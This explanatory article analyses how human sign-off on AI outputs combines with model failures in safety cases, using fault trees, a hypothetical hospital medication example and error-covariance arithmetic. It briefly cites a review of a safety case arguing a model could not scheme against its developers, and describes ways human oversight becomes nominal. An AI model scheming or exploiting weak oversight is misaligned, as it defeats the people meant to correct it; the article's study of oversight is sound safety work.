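# How human sign-off on AI outputs combines with model failures in safety cases

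## Safety cases, human sign-off and what counts as a failure

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently started to do so. In an AI safety case, part of the argument often rests on human sign-off, a step at which a person must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that partial automation of tasks such as clinical diagnosis and driving has so far been based on the assumption that human oversight is a central means of reducing risk.

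Having a person check everything a model produces is appealing because the model's mistakes then do harm only when the person gets the same case wrong. How much risk the check removes depends on how often both are wrong on the same case, which cannot be determined from their separate error rates alone.

### What a safety case contains

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues describe the change as part of a new style of regulation, in which the regulator would set goals and the firms that built and ran the plant, which knew it best, would choose how to meet them and justify their choice. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters in the late 1980s. The developer or operator therefore writes the safety case, and a regulator or other decision-maker reads it to decide whether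 the system may run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case in these industries starts with a system's development and lasts until its decommissioning. They criticise much of the work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for focusing mainly on the moment of deployment.

At AI companies, the people who review a safety case may work for the same company as the people who wrote it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, and described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working towards. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent,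 the training team answers it, and senior leaders review the result, each with the power to veto the run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. People also call this kind of approval "signing off" a safety case, but it covers a whole training run, whereas human sign-off on outputs happens inside a working system, once per output, possibly thousands of times a week.

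The document itself has three kinds of ingredient. A claim states something about the system, evidence is what the writers have measured or recorded, and the argument explains why that evidence should persuade anyone of the claim. Take a hospital in which an AI drafts medication orders and a pharmacist signs each one. A very short safety case might run:

- Claim: wrong orders seldom reach patients.
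- Argument: a qualified person approves every output, and a qualified person will stop a wrong order.
- Evidence: the signature log and the pharmacists' licences.

The argument line contains two smaller claims. The evidence strongly supports the first, that a qualified person approves every output, because the log has a signature for every order that went out and the licences show who was qualified to sign. There is no evidence for the second, that the person will stop a wrong order. A signature shows that the pharmacist approved an order, but not whether the order was right. Even a long record of rejected orders would not show how many wrong ones were approved.

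Feakins and colleagues point to a similar gap in a published framework, where the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Engineers often draw the structure of a safety case as a diagram and record defeaters against it, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. This makes a missing step easier to spot. It also helps to identify the kind of claim being made. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under some constraint. The hospital is really making the second kind of claim, that wrong orders seldom reach patients provided that the pharmacist's check works.

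A safety case is not reassuring merely because it exists. Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that industries adopt it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it is useful. They also mention the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which drew attention to the danger that safety cases become mere paperwork. A reader therefore has to test each inference, and for the hospital that means testing whether a pharmacist's approval stops errors.

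### How sign-off differs from advice and from monitoring

Under sign-off, the AI produces the output before the person acts, and the output has no effect until they do. Other arrangements that people loosely call "human in the loop" lack one or both of these features.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. A specialist looks at the film and the marks, then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. The software gives advice but proposes no decision, so the specialist has nothing to approve. A pharmacist at a sign-off step, by contrast, sees a finished order, including the drug and dose, and a button to accept it.

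With monitoring, outputs take effect as the system produces them, and a person steps in if something looks wrong. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of anomaly detection, where nobody watches continuously but an alert calls in a person who can intervene. The paper distinguishes monitoring from review after the event, which can correct or compensate for a bad decision but not prevent it.

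A crude way to distinguish sign-off, monitoring and advice is to imagine that the person falls asleep. With sign-off, orders pile up and no patient receives anything. With monitoring, every order goes through, including the wrong ones. With advice, the person makes no decision. Sign-off therefore protects patients when the reviewer is absent, but not when the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading. In that case the hospital is in much the same position as if it had no reviewer, except that its log records the orders as approved.

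Manheim and Homewood have this worry about people whose whole job is to approve decisions a computer has already made. They argue that some systems include a human as a formality, with a design that leaves no real room for the human's judgment. They think approval can work, but they ask for intentional design and "a substantive argument that the system as constructed accomplishes this". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a related complaint about a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. It objects, among other things, that the case did not adequately specify in operational terms what the oversight consisted of.

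In the hospital, an operational description would cover what the pharmacist sees (the draft alone, or the patient's records as well), how much time they have for each order, and what happens after a rejection. It would also have to cover the workplace. Habli and colleagues mention organisations in which staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI, and a pharmacist there has formal authority to reject an order but cannot use it in practice.

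### Two ways for the system to fail

Counting failures requires first deciding what the system includes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector, which can be described as an automated line with a separate inspector or as one system that includes a person. The second description is more useful for the hospital, because patients receive only what the AI and the pharmacist produce together. A wrong draft is then a component failure, and the system fails if the final decision is wrong.

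Here, a model failure is an output that is wrong for the case at hand, whatever the cause. Strigini and colleagues apply the same rule to both the X-ray software and the specialist. A wrong output from the software counts as a failure whether it comes from a coding error or an unavoidable limit of its pattern recognition. A specialist's wrong decision counts even if the film was misleading and nobody could have done better. The rule is for counting harm, not assigning blame, and a patient who receives ten times the right dose is harmed whether or not the software had a bug.

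With this boundary, the hospital's system can fail in two ways. The AI can draft a wrong order, which the pharmacist approves or changes into a different wrong order. Or the AI can draft a right order, which the pharmacist rejects or changes into a wrong one. Similarly, in the X-ray case, the specialist may send home a patient who has cancer or recall one who is healthy.

Approving a wrong order and rejecting a correct one can both hurt people. The second failure leaves a patient waiting for an antibiotic or gives them the wrong one. But a safety case has to specify which failure it covers, because the easiest way to reduce one is to increase the other. A pharmacist who rejected every order would let no wrong ones through, but no patients would be treated. Strigini and colleagues note that in pattern detection one can often greatly reduce missed cases by tolerating more false alarms, up to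 the point where the false alarms make the tool useless. They state at the start that their own calculations cover only missed cancers.

Engineers who care about both missed detections and false alarms write a separate requirement for each. A single accuracy figure would let a developer reduce one by increasing the other without disclosing it. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. Under one requirement, the service must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the region. Under another, it must not raise more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

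### Four probabilities and 10,000 orders

Now suppose that the hospital's AI drafts 10,000 orders, 200 of them wrong, and a pharmacist signs, changes or rejects each one. The hospital has also tested the pharmacist without the AI on a similar mix of orders and found an error rate of 10%. These figures are hypothetical, but a 10% error rate is not far-fetched for a skilled professional. Strigini and colleagues say that specialists may miss well over 10% of the cancers in breast X-rays.

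Here, the probability of an event means its share of cases over a long run. If 200 of 10,000 draft orders are wrong, the probability that a draft is wrong is 2%. A conditional probability is an event's share of only the cases that meet some condition. The probability that the final decision is wrong given that the draft was wrong is therefore the share of those 200 wrong drafts that led to a wrong final decision. If 30 did, this probability is 30 out of 200, or 15%.

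Four such quantities are enough to describe the pharmacist and the model.

| Symbol | What it measures | Cases counted | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | probability that the model's output is wrong | all 10,000 orders | 2% |
| u, the unaided error rate | probability that the pharmacist gets a case wrong when working without the AI output | the test without the AI | 10% |
| q, the miss probability | probability that the final decision is wrong, given that the draft was wrong | the 200 wrong drafts | not yet known |
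| s, the error rate on right outputs | probability that the final decision is wrong, given that the draft was right | the 9,800 right drafts | not yet known |

The catch rate is one minus q. The share of all final decisions that are wrong is

p × q + (1 − p) × s,

where the first term counts wrong orders that take effect and the second counts right orders that the pharmacist rejects or spoils. The claim "wrong orders seldom reach patients" concerns p × q.

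Adding up the terms and reporting only the total can be misleading. If q is 10% and s is 2%, 20 wrong orders take effect and the pharmacist spoils 196 right ones. That makes 216 wrong final decisions, compared with 200 for the AI alone. Judged by the total, sign-off makes the hospital slightly worse, even though it cuts the number of wrong drafts that take effect from 200 to 20. Whether sign-off is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of failure does, which the total doesn't show.

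The usual way to get a q of 10% is to assume independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other, as with successive coin tosses. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities, which is why engineers multiply probabilities at an AND gate in a fault tree. If the pharmacist's failures are independent of the model's, and the pharmacist errs at the same 10% rate as in the test, both fail on 2% × 10% = 0.2% of orders, so 20 wrong orders pass in every 10,000.

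This calculation uses u where it should use q. The hospital measured u over orders in general, with no draft on the screen, whereas q is the miss probability for the 200 orders that the model got wrong, when the pharmacist can see the model's incorrect draft.

If the pharmacist worked alone on all 10,000 orders, they would make about 1,000 mistakes. The hospital's two measured rates, p and u, don't determine how many of those mistakes fall among the 200 orders that the model gets wrong. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 200 without changing either rate.

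The draft itself may also affect how well the reviewer performs. Strigini and colleagues warn that there is no evidence that a person who receives wrong advice performs the same as a person who receives none. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, is one reason to expect a difference. In one of their examples, the specialists have lost faith in the software and disregard it, so their decisions are the same on average whether it succeeds or fails (q equals s in the notation above). Yet both q and s may differ from the unaided rate, u, because the marks on the film distract the specialists.

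The hospital knows p and u, but its safety case needs q. What has to be true of the orders, the model and the pharmacist for 20 to be the right number?

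## Which failures must coincide: AND, OR and mixed arrangements

The figure of 20 is right only if both the model and the pharmacist must fail before a wrong order reaches a patient, as is the case with sign-off. In other arrangements of the same model and pharmacist, either failure alone is enough, and the combined failure rate can be almost sixty times higher. We assume for now that the two fail independently, so that only the arrangement affects the combined rate.

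### Fault trees and block diagrams

Engineers use a fault tree to work out which combinations of failures cause an accident. The top event is the failure of the whole system, such as "a wrong order reaches a patient". The basic events at the bottom are failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the events. An AND gate's output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, traces the method to the analysis of a missile launch control system in 1961.

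For two failures, A and B, the probabilities are:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Subtracting P(A and B) avoids counting the cases with both failures twice. If the failures are independent, P(B given A) is just P(B).

Suppose doctors at the hospital write some orders themselves, and the AI and the pharmacist both check these for danger. The AI misses 2% of the dangerous orders and the pharmacist misses 10%. If a dangerous order goes out only when both miss it, 2% × 10% = 0.2% get through, or 2 in every 1,000. If it goes out when either one misses it, 2% + 10% − 0.2% = 11.8% get through, or 118 in every 1,000.

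The 0.2% AND figure depends much more on the assumption of independence than the 11.8% OR figure does. The two error rates don't determine how often both failures occur together, so the AND figure could be anything from 0 to 2%, and that upper limit is ten times the estimate. The OR figure can only lie between 10% and 12%. Sign-off is an AND arrangement, so a wrong assumption about dependence can seriously weaken its safety case.

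A reliability block diagram shows the same logic in terms of success. As Strigini and colleagues explain, the system works on a given case if some path runs from the left end of the diagram to the right without crossing a component that fails on that case. Two blocks side by side correspond to an AND gate in a fault tree, because both must fail to block every path. If the blocks are in a row, either failure blocks the only path, so they correspond to an OR gate. This is easy to get backwards because people naturally describe two blocks in a row by saying that this one *and* that one must work.

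### Fewer misses, more false alarms

If either checker can hold an order, a dangerous order gets through only when both miss it, but a safe order is held when either one wrongly objects. An arrangement that is AND for missed hazards is therefore OR for false alarms. Suppose the AI wrongly objects to 2% of safe orders and the pharmacist to 10%. Together they let through 2 of every 1,000 dangerous orders and hold 118 of every 1,000 safe ones. If the hospital instead holds an order only when both object, 118 of every 1,000 dangerous orders get through and 2 of every 1,000 safe ones are held.

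Real detectors can be much less accurate than this, which makes the choice harder. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography AI with human readers on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The AI cleared 94.3% of the women without cancer and the reader cleared 95.2%. If the two erred independently, recalling a woman whenever either flagged her mammogram would miss 26% of cancers and recall 10% of healthy women. Recalling her only when both flagged it would miss 76% of cancers and recall 0.3% of healthy women.

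A safety case that covers only missed hazards would always favour the first rule. In the account of effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight should also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

### Five arrangements

The table gives the logical form of five common arrangements for both types of failure.

| Arrangement | Harm gets through if | The right outcome is blocked if |
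|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | the AI's output is wrong AND the person approves it | the AI fails to produce the right output OR the person rejects it |
| Either party can raise the alarm | the AI misses the hazard AND the person misses it | the AI raises a false alarm OR the person does |
| The AI selects which cases a person sees | the AI misses the hazard OR the person misses it | the AI flags a safe case AND the person agrees |
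| A person can stop an action under way | the AI acts wrongly AND the person fails to stop it in time | the AI fails to take the right action OR the person stops it |
| Two people must confirm | the AI is wrong AND the first person confirms AND the second confirms | the AI fails to find the right answer OR the first person refuses OR the second refuses |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person at a mandatory sign-off step a "gate" (unrelated to the gates in a fault tree). In the hospital example, the pharmacist approves 20 of the 200 wrong drafts. Suppose the pharmacist can only approve or reject, and also rejects 10% of the 9,800 right drafts. Then 1,180 patients do not get the right order at the first attempt: 980 whose right drafts were rejected, 180 whose wrong drafts were rejected, and 20 who got wrong orders. This is 11.8% of patients, the same as the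 OR figure, although only 0.2% get a wrong order. Letting the pharmacist rewrite drafts would help many of the 180, though a rewritten order can contain a new mistake.

The clearest version of "either party can raise the alarm" is a procedure for the X-ray software that Strigini and colleagues studied. The specialist examines the film alone, then looks at any further features that the software has marked. A suspicious feature escapes notice only if the specialist overlooks it and the software fails to mark it. But the specialist alone decides whether a feature looks like cancer, so the block diagram places that judgment in series after the two parallel blocks. Suppose the software fails to mark 2% of cancers, the specialist independently overlooks 10%, and the specialist misjudges 5% of those noticed or marked. The pair then misses 0.2% + 99.8% × 5%, or about 5.2%. Even if the software marked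 every cancer, the pair would still miss 5%.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers a system that combines elements of this arrangement and the next. The study followed more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in the German screening programme. The AI raised a "safety net" alert on films it confidently rated as suspicious, labelled others as confidently normal, and made no prediction on the rest. The alerts give radiologists a second chance to detect a cancer they overlooked. The "normal" labels reduce the chance of detection to the extent that radiologists stop looking closely at those films.

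When the AI selects which cases a person sees, the person cannot catch hazards in the cases it leaves out. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, cites studies in which 45% to 53% of women at low risk could safely skip review by a radiologist. This would save a lot of work and may let radiologists concentrate on harder films, but they cannot catch cancers in films they never see. If the hospital's pharmacist checked only the orders the AI flagged instead of every order, the share of dangerous orders getting through would rise from 0.2% to 11.8%. This would happen without either checker becoming any worse, and the hospital could still truthfully tell a regulator that a pharmacist reviews orders.

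Stopping an action under way has the same AND gate as approval, but outputs take effect by default, as they do with monitoring. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind, from gate to "switch", between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time". An older scale of automation puts the two next to each other, as if the second were just slightly more automated. Baum and Laux care about whether the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, so checking a batch of orders before release still counts. Some actions, such as a self-driving car's emergency braking, happen too fast for a person to veto. Stopping can also be dangerous, so the EU's AI Act asks for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

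Under Article 14(5) of the same law, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system (one that recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces) unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to 27 July 2026). The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

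Suppose a system produces 10,000 matches, 200 of them wrong, and two people must both confirm a match before it is accepted. If each person decides wrongly in 10% of cases, the first confirms 20 of the wrong matches and the second confirms 2 of those 20. Both confirm only 7,938 of the 9,800 right matches, so the rule blocks the other 1,862. That may be a good trade where the main fear is that police or officials will act against the wrong person. The rule does not help when the system fails to recognise the person at all. The figure of 2 is also correct only if the second person is as good at catching the first person's mistakes as at catching any others, even though both look at the same two photographs.

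### What "the reviewer fails" includes

So far "the pharmacist fails" has been a single event, but several things can cause it. A pharmacist may not look at the order, look without noticing the mistake, notice something odd but judge it harmless, act too late, or object but lack the authority to stop the order. An OR gate joins these causes because any one of them is enough for the check to fail. Acting too late matters most where outputs take effect by default. At a sign-off step, a slow pharmacist delays treatment rather than letting the mistake through, unless a growing queue pushes them to approve orders they have not finished reading.

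The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, uses an OR arrangement in its method for estimating how often human operators fail. A critical task fails if there is a failure of detection, understanding, decision-making, action or coordination between teams. The method separately includes the probability, P_t, that the task takes longer than the time available. If P_c is the probability of failing even with enough time, the overall probability of failure is 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t), which is the OR formula for independent events.

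Small chances of failure add up under an OR gate. If each of the pharmacist's five ways to fail had a 2% chance, independently of the others, the pharmacist would fail on 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of wrong orders, close to the 10% in the example. Halving one of the five chances would only reduce this to 8.7%. But if the pharmacist had no time to look at half of the orders on a night shift, the figure would rise to 54%, even with the other four chances still at 2%.

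It therefore helps to find the largest source of failure first. Engineers list the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. For sign-off, each minimal cut set combines a wrong draft with one way the pharmacist can fail. Jahanian analyzes an industrial safety function with seven minimal cut sets, where the failure of both valves accounts for about 95% of the total. Better sensors would hardly help in that case. Similarly, training a pharmacist to spot dosage errors would hardly help if everyone ignores the pharmacist's objections.

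*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) turns several of these branches into conditions that an organisation can check. For example, the time allowed for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs, and the reviewer must not belong to the team that builds or operates the model. The paper also points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment. In fault-tree terms, one branch under the OR gate then has a probability close to 1, so the AND gate above it provides almost no protection.

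### Radpour's argument for AI as a second layer

AND-gate logic can also support using an unreliable AI. LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models can identify hazards in scientific laboratories, concludes that current models are unsafe to deploy there because none exceeded 70% accuracy at hazard identification. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that this judges the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 40%, the pair misses only 20% × 40% = 8%. Radpour calculates that for a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half the hazards, adding an AI with 70% accuracy would cut the missed share to 15%.

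This is a sound objection to a fixed pass mark, because a mediocre detector can be useful if it detects what the person overlooks. However, the 8% figure rests on two assumptions that Radpour acknowledges but leaves out of the calculation.

One is that the errors are at most weakly correlated. Of every 100 hazards, the researcher overlooks 20 and the AI overlooks 40, but the AI could catch all of the researcher's 20 or none of them. If the AI overlooked 70% of the hazards that the researcher overlooked, the pair would miss 14 of the 100. Radpour expects little correlation because language models do not get tired or grow used to danger. That is a good reason to expect the AI to catch hazards that the researcher misses through lapses of attention, but not hazards that are hard for both to see, such as one that the written protocol leaves out.

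The other assumption is that the researcher acts on every correct flag. If they dismissed half of the correct flags on hazards they had overlooked, the pair would again miss 14%. Radpour treats false positives as "operational friction" compared with a missed hazard, but they are a likely reason for people to start dismissing flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 laboratory tasks contain a hazard, and that the AI flags 60% of the hazardous tasks and 10% of the safe ones. It raises 125 flags, of which 95 are false. The researcher has already noticed most of the hazards behind the other 30, so only about 6 flags, one in twenty, point to a hazard they had overlooked. Few researchers would investigate all 125 with equal care.

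There is some evidence that pairs improve in practice. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. In a simulation in the British mammography study, replacing the second human reader with the AI increased cancer detection by 17.7%. The clinical figures are more persuasive on this point because they come from people who had the AI's advice and could ignore it.

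None of this carries over directly to sign-off. When the AI is a second layer, a researcher who ignores it still catches 80% of hazards and loses only what the AI would have added. When the AI writes the first draft, a reviewer who contributes nothing approves everything, and the patient gets whatever the AI produced. If the AI is 60% accurate, 40% of orders would be wrong. Radpour's argument is therefore much stronger support for adding an AI to work that people already check than for having people check work that an AI has started to do.

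### Accepting the AI's output or falling back

A mixed arrangement avoids some of this difficulty by keeping the existing process in reserve. The AI produces an output, a check decides whether to admit it, and anything the check does not admit goes to a fallback, such as a person doing the work by hand. The final result is wrong if the check admits a wrong output, or if it turns the output away and the fallback then fails. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, works out when this is at least as reliable as the existing process:

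d_gate − d_M ≥ P(E) × [q_M(E) − η − γ]

Suppose the hospital has an automatic check that compares each draft with written rules about doses, allergies and drug interactions. Drafts that pass go straight to the patient. When a draft fails, the pharmacist writes the order from scratch, as they did for every patient before the hospital used the AI. The values are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Hospital |
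|---|---|---|
| d_gate | probability that the released order is right under the new arrangement | to be found |
| d_M | probability that the order would be right under the existing process | 90% |
| P(E) | probability that the check admits the AI's draft | 80% |
| η | share of admitted drafts that break the written rules | 0.5% |
| γ | share of admitted drafts that satisfy the rules but are still wrong for the patient | 1% |
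| q_M(E) | error rate the existing process would have on the same orders that the check admits | 3% |

q_M(E) concerns the pharmacist working alone, on orders for which the AI's draft happened to pass. It is not the miss probability q, although both use the same letter.

Tan assumes that, on the orders the check turns away, the fallback is right as often as the existing process would have been, so those orders do not affect the improvement. On the admitted orders, the AI's errors, which are at most η + γ, replace the pharmacist's errors, q_M(E). The improvement is therefore at least 80% × (3% − 0.5% − 1%) = 1.2 percentage points, or 120 fewer wrong orders in every 10,000. Tan's exact version adds a term ω inside the brackets for admitted drafts that break a rule but are still right, such as an unusually high dose that the patient needs. Those drafts are not errors, so leaving ω out can only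 understate the improvement.

The easiest mistake is to use the pharmacist's overall error rate for q_M(E). With 10% in place of 3%, the formula would give a bound of 680 fewer wrong orders. But the check probably admits the easy orders, on which the pharmacist seldom errs. If the pharmacist erred on only 1% of these, the bound would be negative, and the new arrangement could release up to 40 more wrong orders than before.

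If the check provably enforces the rules, η is zero. If the rules also captured everything that makes an order right, γ would be zero too, and the new arrangement could never be worse than the old one, even with a terrible AI, because bad drafts would go to the pharmacist. Tan warns that approving a set of rules does not make them complete. Without a proof that the check enforces the rules, the hospital has to estimate η from samples. It would have to inspect about 299 independent admitted drafts and find no violations to show with 95% confidence that η is below 1%.

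Tan declines to apply the formula to sign-off by putting the pharmacist in place of the automatic check. The framework sets no limit on η when a person decides what to admit. For human approval, it guarantees only that an identified, authorised person accepted the output and that a record exists. It makes no claim about how likely the output is to be right. The fallback assumption is also in doubt. A pharmacist who rejects a draft and writes a new order has already seen the AI's proposal, so their error rate from before the AI was introduced may no longer apply.

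## Why reviewer and model fail on the same cases

The estimate of 20 wrong orders assumes that the pharmacist is no more likely to err on the 200 orders the AI gets wrong than on any others, which would be surprising. An order for a patient with failing kidneys who already takes nine drugs is harder than most, and the same difficulties may cause both the AI and the pharmacist to make mistakes. The two can therefore fail on the same cases without communicating. To isolate this effect, suppose for now that the pharmacist decides on each order without seeing the AI's draft, and that a wrong order goes out only if both get it wrong.

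### Easy and hard orders

Say that 9,000 of the hospital's 10,000 orders are easy and 1,000 are hard. Within each group, the AI and the pharmacist err independently.

| | Easy orders | Hard orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI's error rate | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Pharmacist's unaided error rate | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Wrong drafts | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts on which the pharmacist errs too | 4.5 | 60.5 | 65 |

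The overall error rates are still 2% and 10%, but 65 wrong orders get through, not 20.

The hard orders make up a tenth of the total but account for 110 of the 200 wrong drafts. Learning that a draft is wrong therefore raises the probability that the order is hard from 10% to 55%, and the pharmacist does badly on hard orders. The miss probability, q, is 65 out of 200, or 32.5%, more than three times the unaided error rate, u. The pharmacist would catch 67.5% of wrong drafts, rather than the 90% a hospital might have expected.

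The result also depends on the demand profile, which is how often each kind of case occurs. If the hospital opened a transplant ward and hard orders doubled to 2,000 in every 10,000, then 125 wrong orders would get through, even though neither the AI nor the pharmacist had become worse at either kind.

### The covariance formula

On a given kind of order, the AI errs with probability m and the pharmacist errs with probability h. Averaged over all orders, m is p (2%) and h is u (10%). If their errors are independent within each kind of order (conditional independence), both err on that kind with probability m × h. The probability that both err on a random order is then the average of m × h over all orders.

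To compare this with p × u, split each error rate into its average and its deviation from the average, so that m = p + (m − p) and h = u + (h − u). Multiplying out gives

m × h = p × u + p × (h − u) + u × (m − p) + (m − p) × (h − u).

Deviations from an average cancel out, so h − u and m − p both average to zero over all orders and the two middle terms disappear. What remains is

probability that both err = p × u + average of (m − p) × (h − u).

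The last term is the covariance of m and h. It is positive if the pharmacist tends to do worse than usual on the same orders as the AI. On easy orders, the AI is 1 percentage point better than its average and the pharmacist is 5 points better, which gives (−0.01) × (−0.05) = 0.0005. On hard orders, the AI is 9 points worse and the pharmacist is 45 points worse, which gives 0.09 × 0.45 = 0.0405. Weighted by the shares of easy and hard orders, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0405 = 0.0045. Adding the 0.002 from p × u gives 0.0065, or 65 orders in 10,000. The covariance contributes more than twice as much as p × u, the term people usually calculate.

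Dividing the formula by p gives q = u + covariance / p. In this example, q is 10% + 0.0045 / 0.02 = 32.5%, as before.

The covariance is zero if either the pharmacist's or the AI's error rate is the same for every kind of order. A pharmacist who erred on 10% of easy orders and 10% of hard ones would let 20 wrong orders through, no matter how the AI's errors were divided between the two.

It can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues apply the formula to X-ray software and a specialist, and point out that the software could be very useful if it were especially good at finding the cancers that specialists find hardest, even if it were much worse at finding most others. Suppose the hospital replaced its AI with one that was excellent at checking long lists of drug interactions but unreliable on routine orders. The new AI errs on 3.3% of the easy orders and 0.3% of the hard ones, so it produces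 300 wrong drafts instead of 200. If its errors were independent of the pharmacist's, 30 would get through. Only about 17 do, because nearly all of its mistakes are on orders that the pharmacist finds easy. A hospital that chose between the two AIs on accuracy alone would keep the old one and let through almost four times as many wrong orders.

Sorting cases into easy and hard may not capture all the covariance, because some hard orders are harder than others. Suppose the original AI is always right on 500 of the hard orders and errs on 22% of the other 500, while the pharmacist errs on 20% of the first 500 and 90% of the second. The averages for hard orders are still 11% and 55%, but now about 104 wrong orders get through in total. The figure of 65 assumes that the AI's and the pharmacist's errors are independent within the easy and hard groups, and someone who has only the group averages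 can't tell whether they are.

### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone asked pharmacists to check an AI. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. The method's promise rested on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

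Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

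Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. In fact, more than one failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 of the million tests, and one of the California programs failed on all 323, even though it failed on less than 0.1% of the tests overall. If the California program had been used to check the Virginia one, it would have had an unaided error rate of under 0.1% and a miss probability of 100%.

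Some of the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment independently made the same mistake. One step in the program was to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot about 180°. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They don't think the specification was to blame, since they had already cleaned it up after an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and testing catch the ordinary mistakes and leave the shared misconceptions behind.

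The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so we shouldn't assume the tenfold excess holds in other settings. Redundancy still helped on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular trio.

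Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such failures coincide. For each input, they considered what proportion of a hypothetical population of programmers would write a program that fails on it. This proportion is the input's difficulty. Two programs by randomly chosen programmers have the same probability of failing on a given input, so m and h are equal and their covariance becomes the variance of difficulty. This variance is positive unless every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, so in practice two such programs will fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the programmers never meet.

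The effect can be very large when failures are rare but concentrated. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program handles five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and every programmer handles it correctly. A single program fails 0.58% of the time on average. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a 0.003% chance that both fail, but the true figure is 0.37%, so the second program removes only about a third of the failures.

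Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance becomes a covariance again, which may be small or even negative. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches a similar conclusion for redundant hardware. Deliberately different components could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. A pharmacist and an AI fit Littlewood and Miller's model better, since they acquired their skills in very different ways. The theory doesn't determine whether their covariance is positive, because that depends on whether the same orders are hard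 for both.

### Is a person a more independent check than a second model?

If people and AI models find different cases hard, a pharmacist should be a better check on an AI than another AI with the same error rate. The argument against using a second AI is fairly strong. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) warn in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that two supposedly different models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so using one AI to check another is prone to shared failures.

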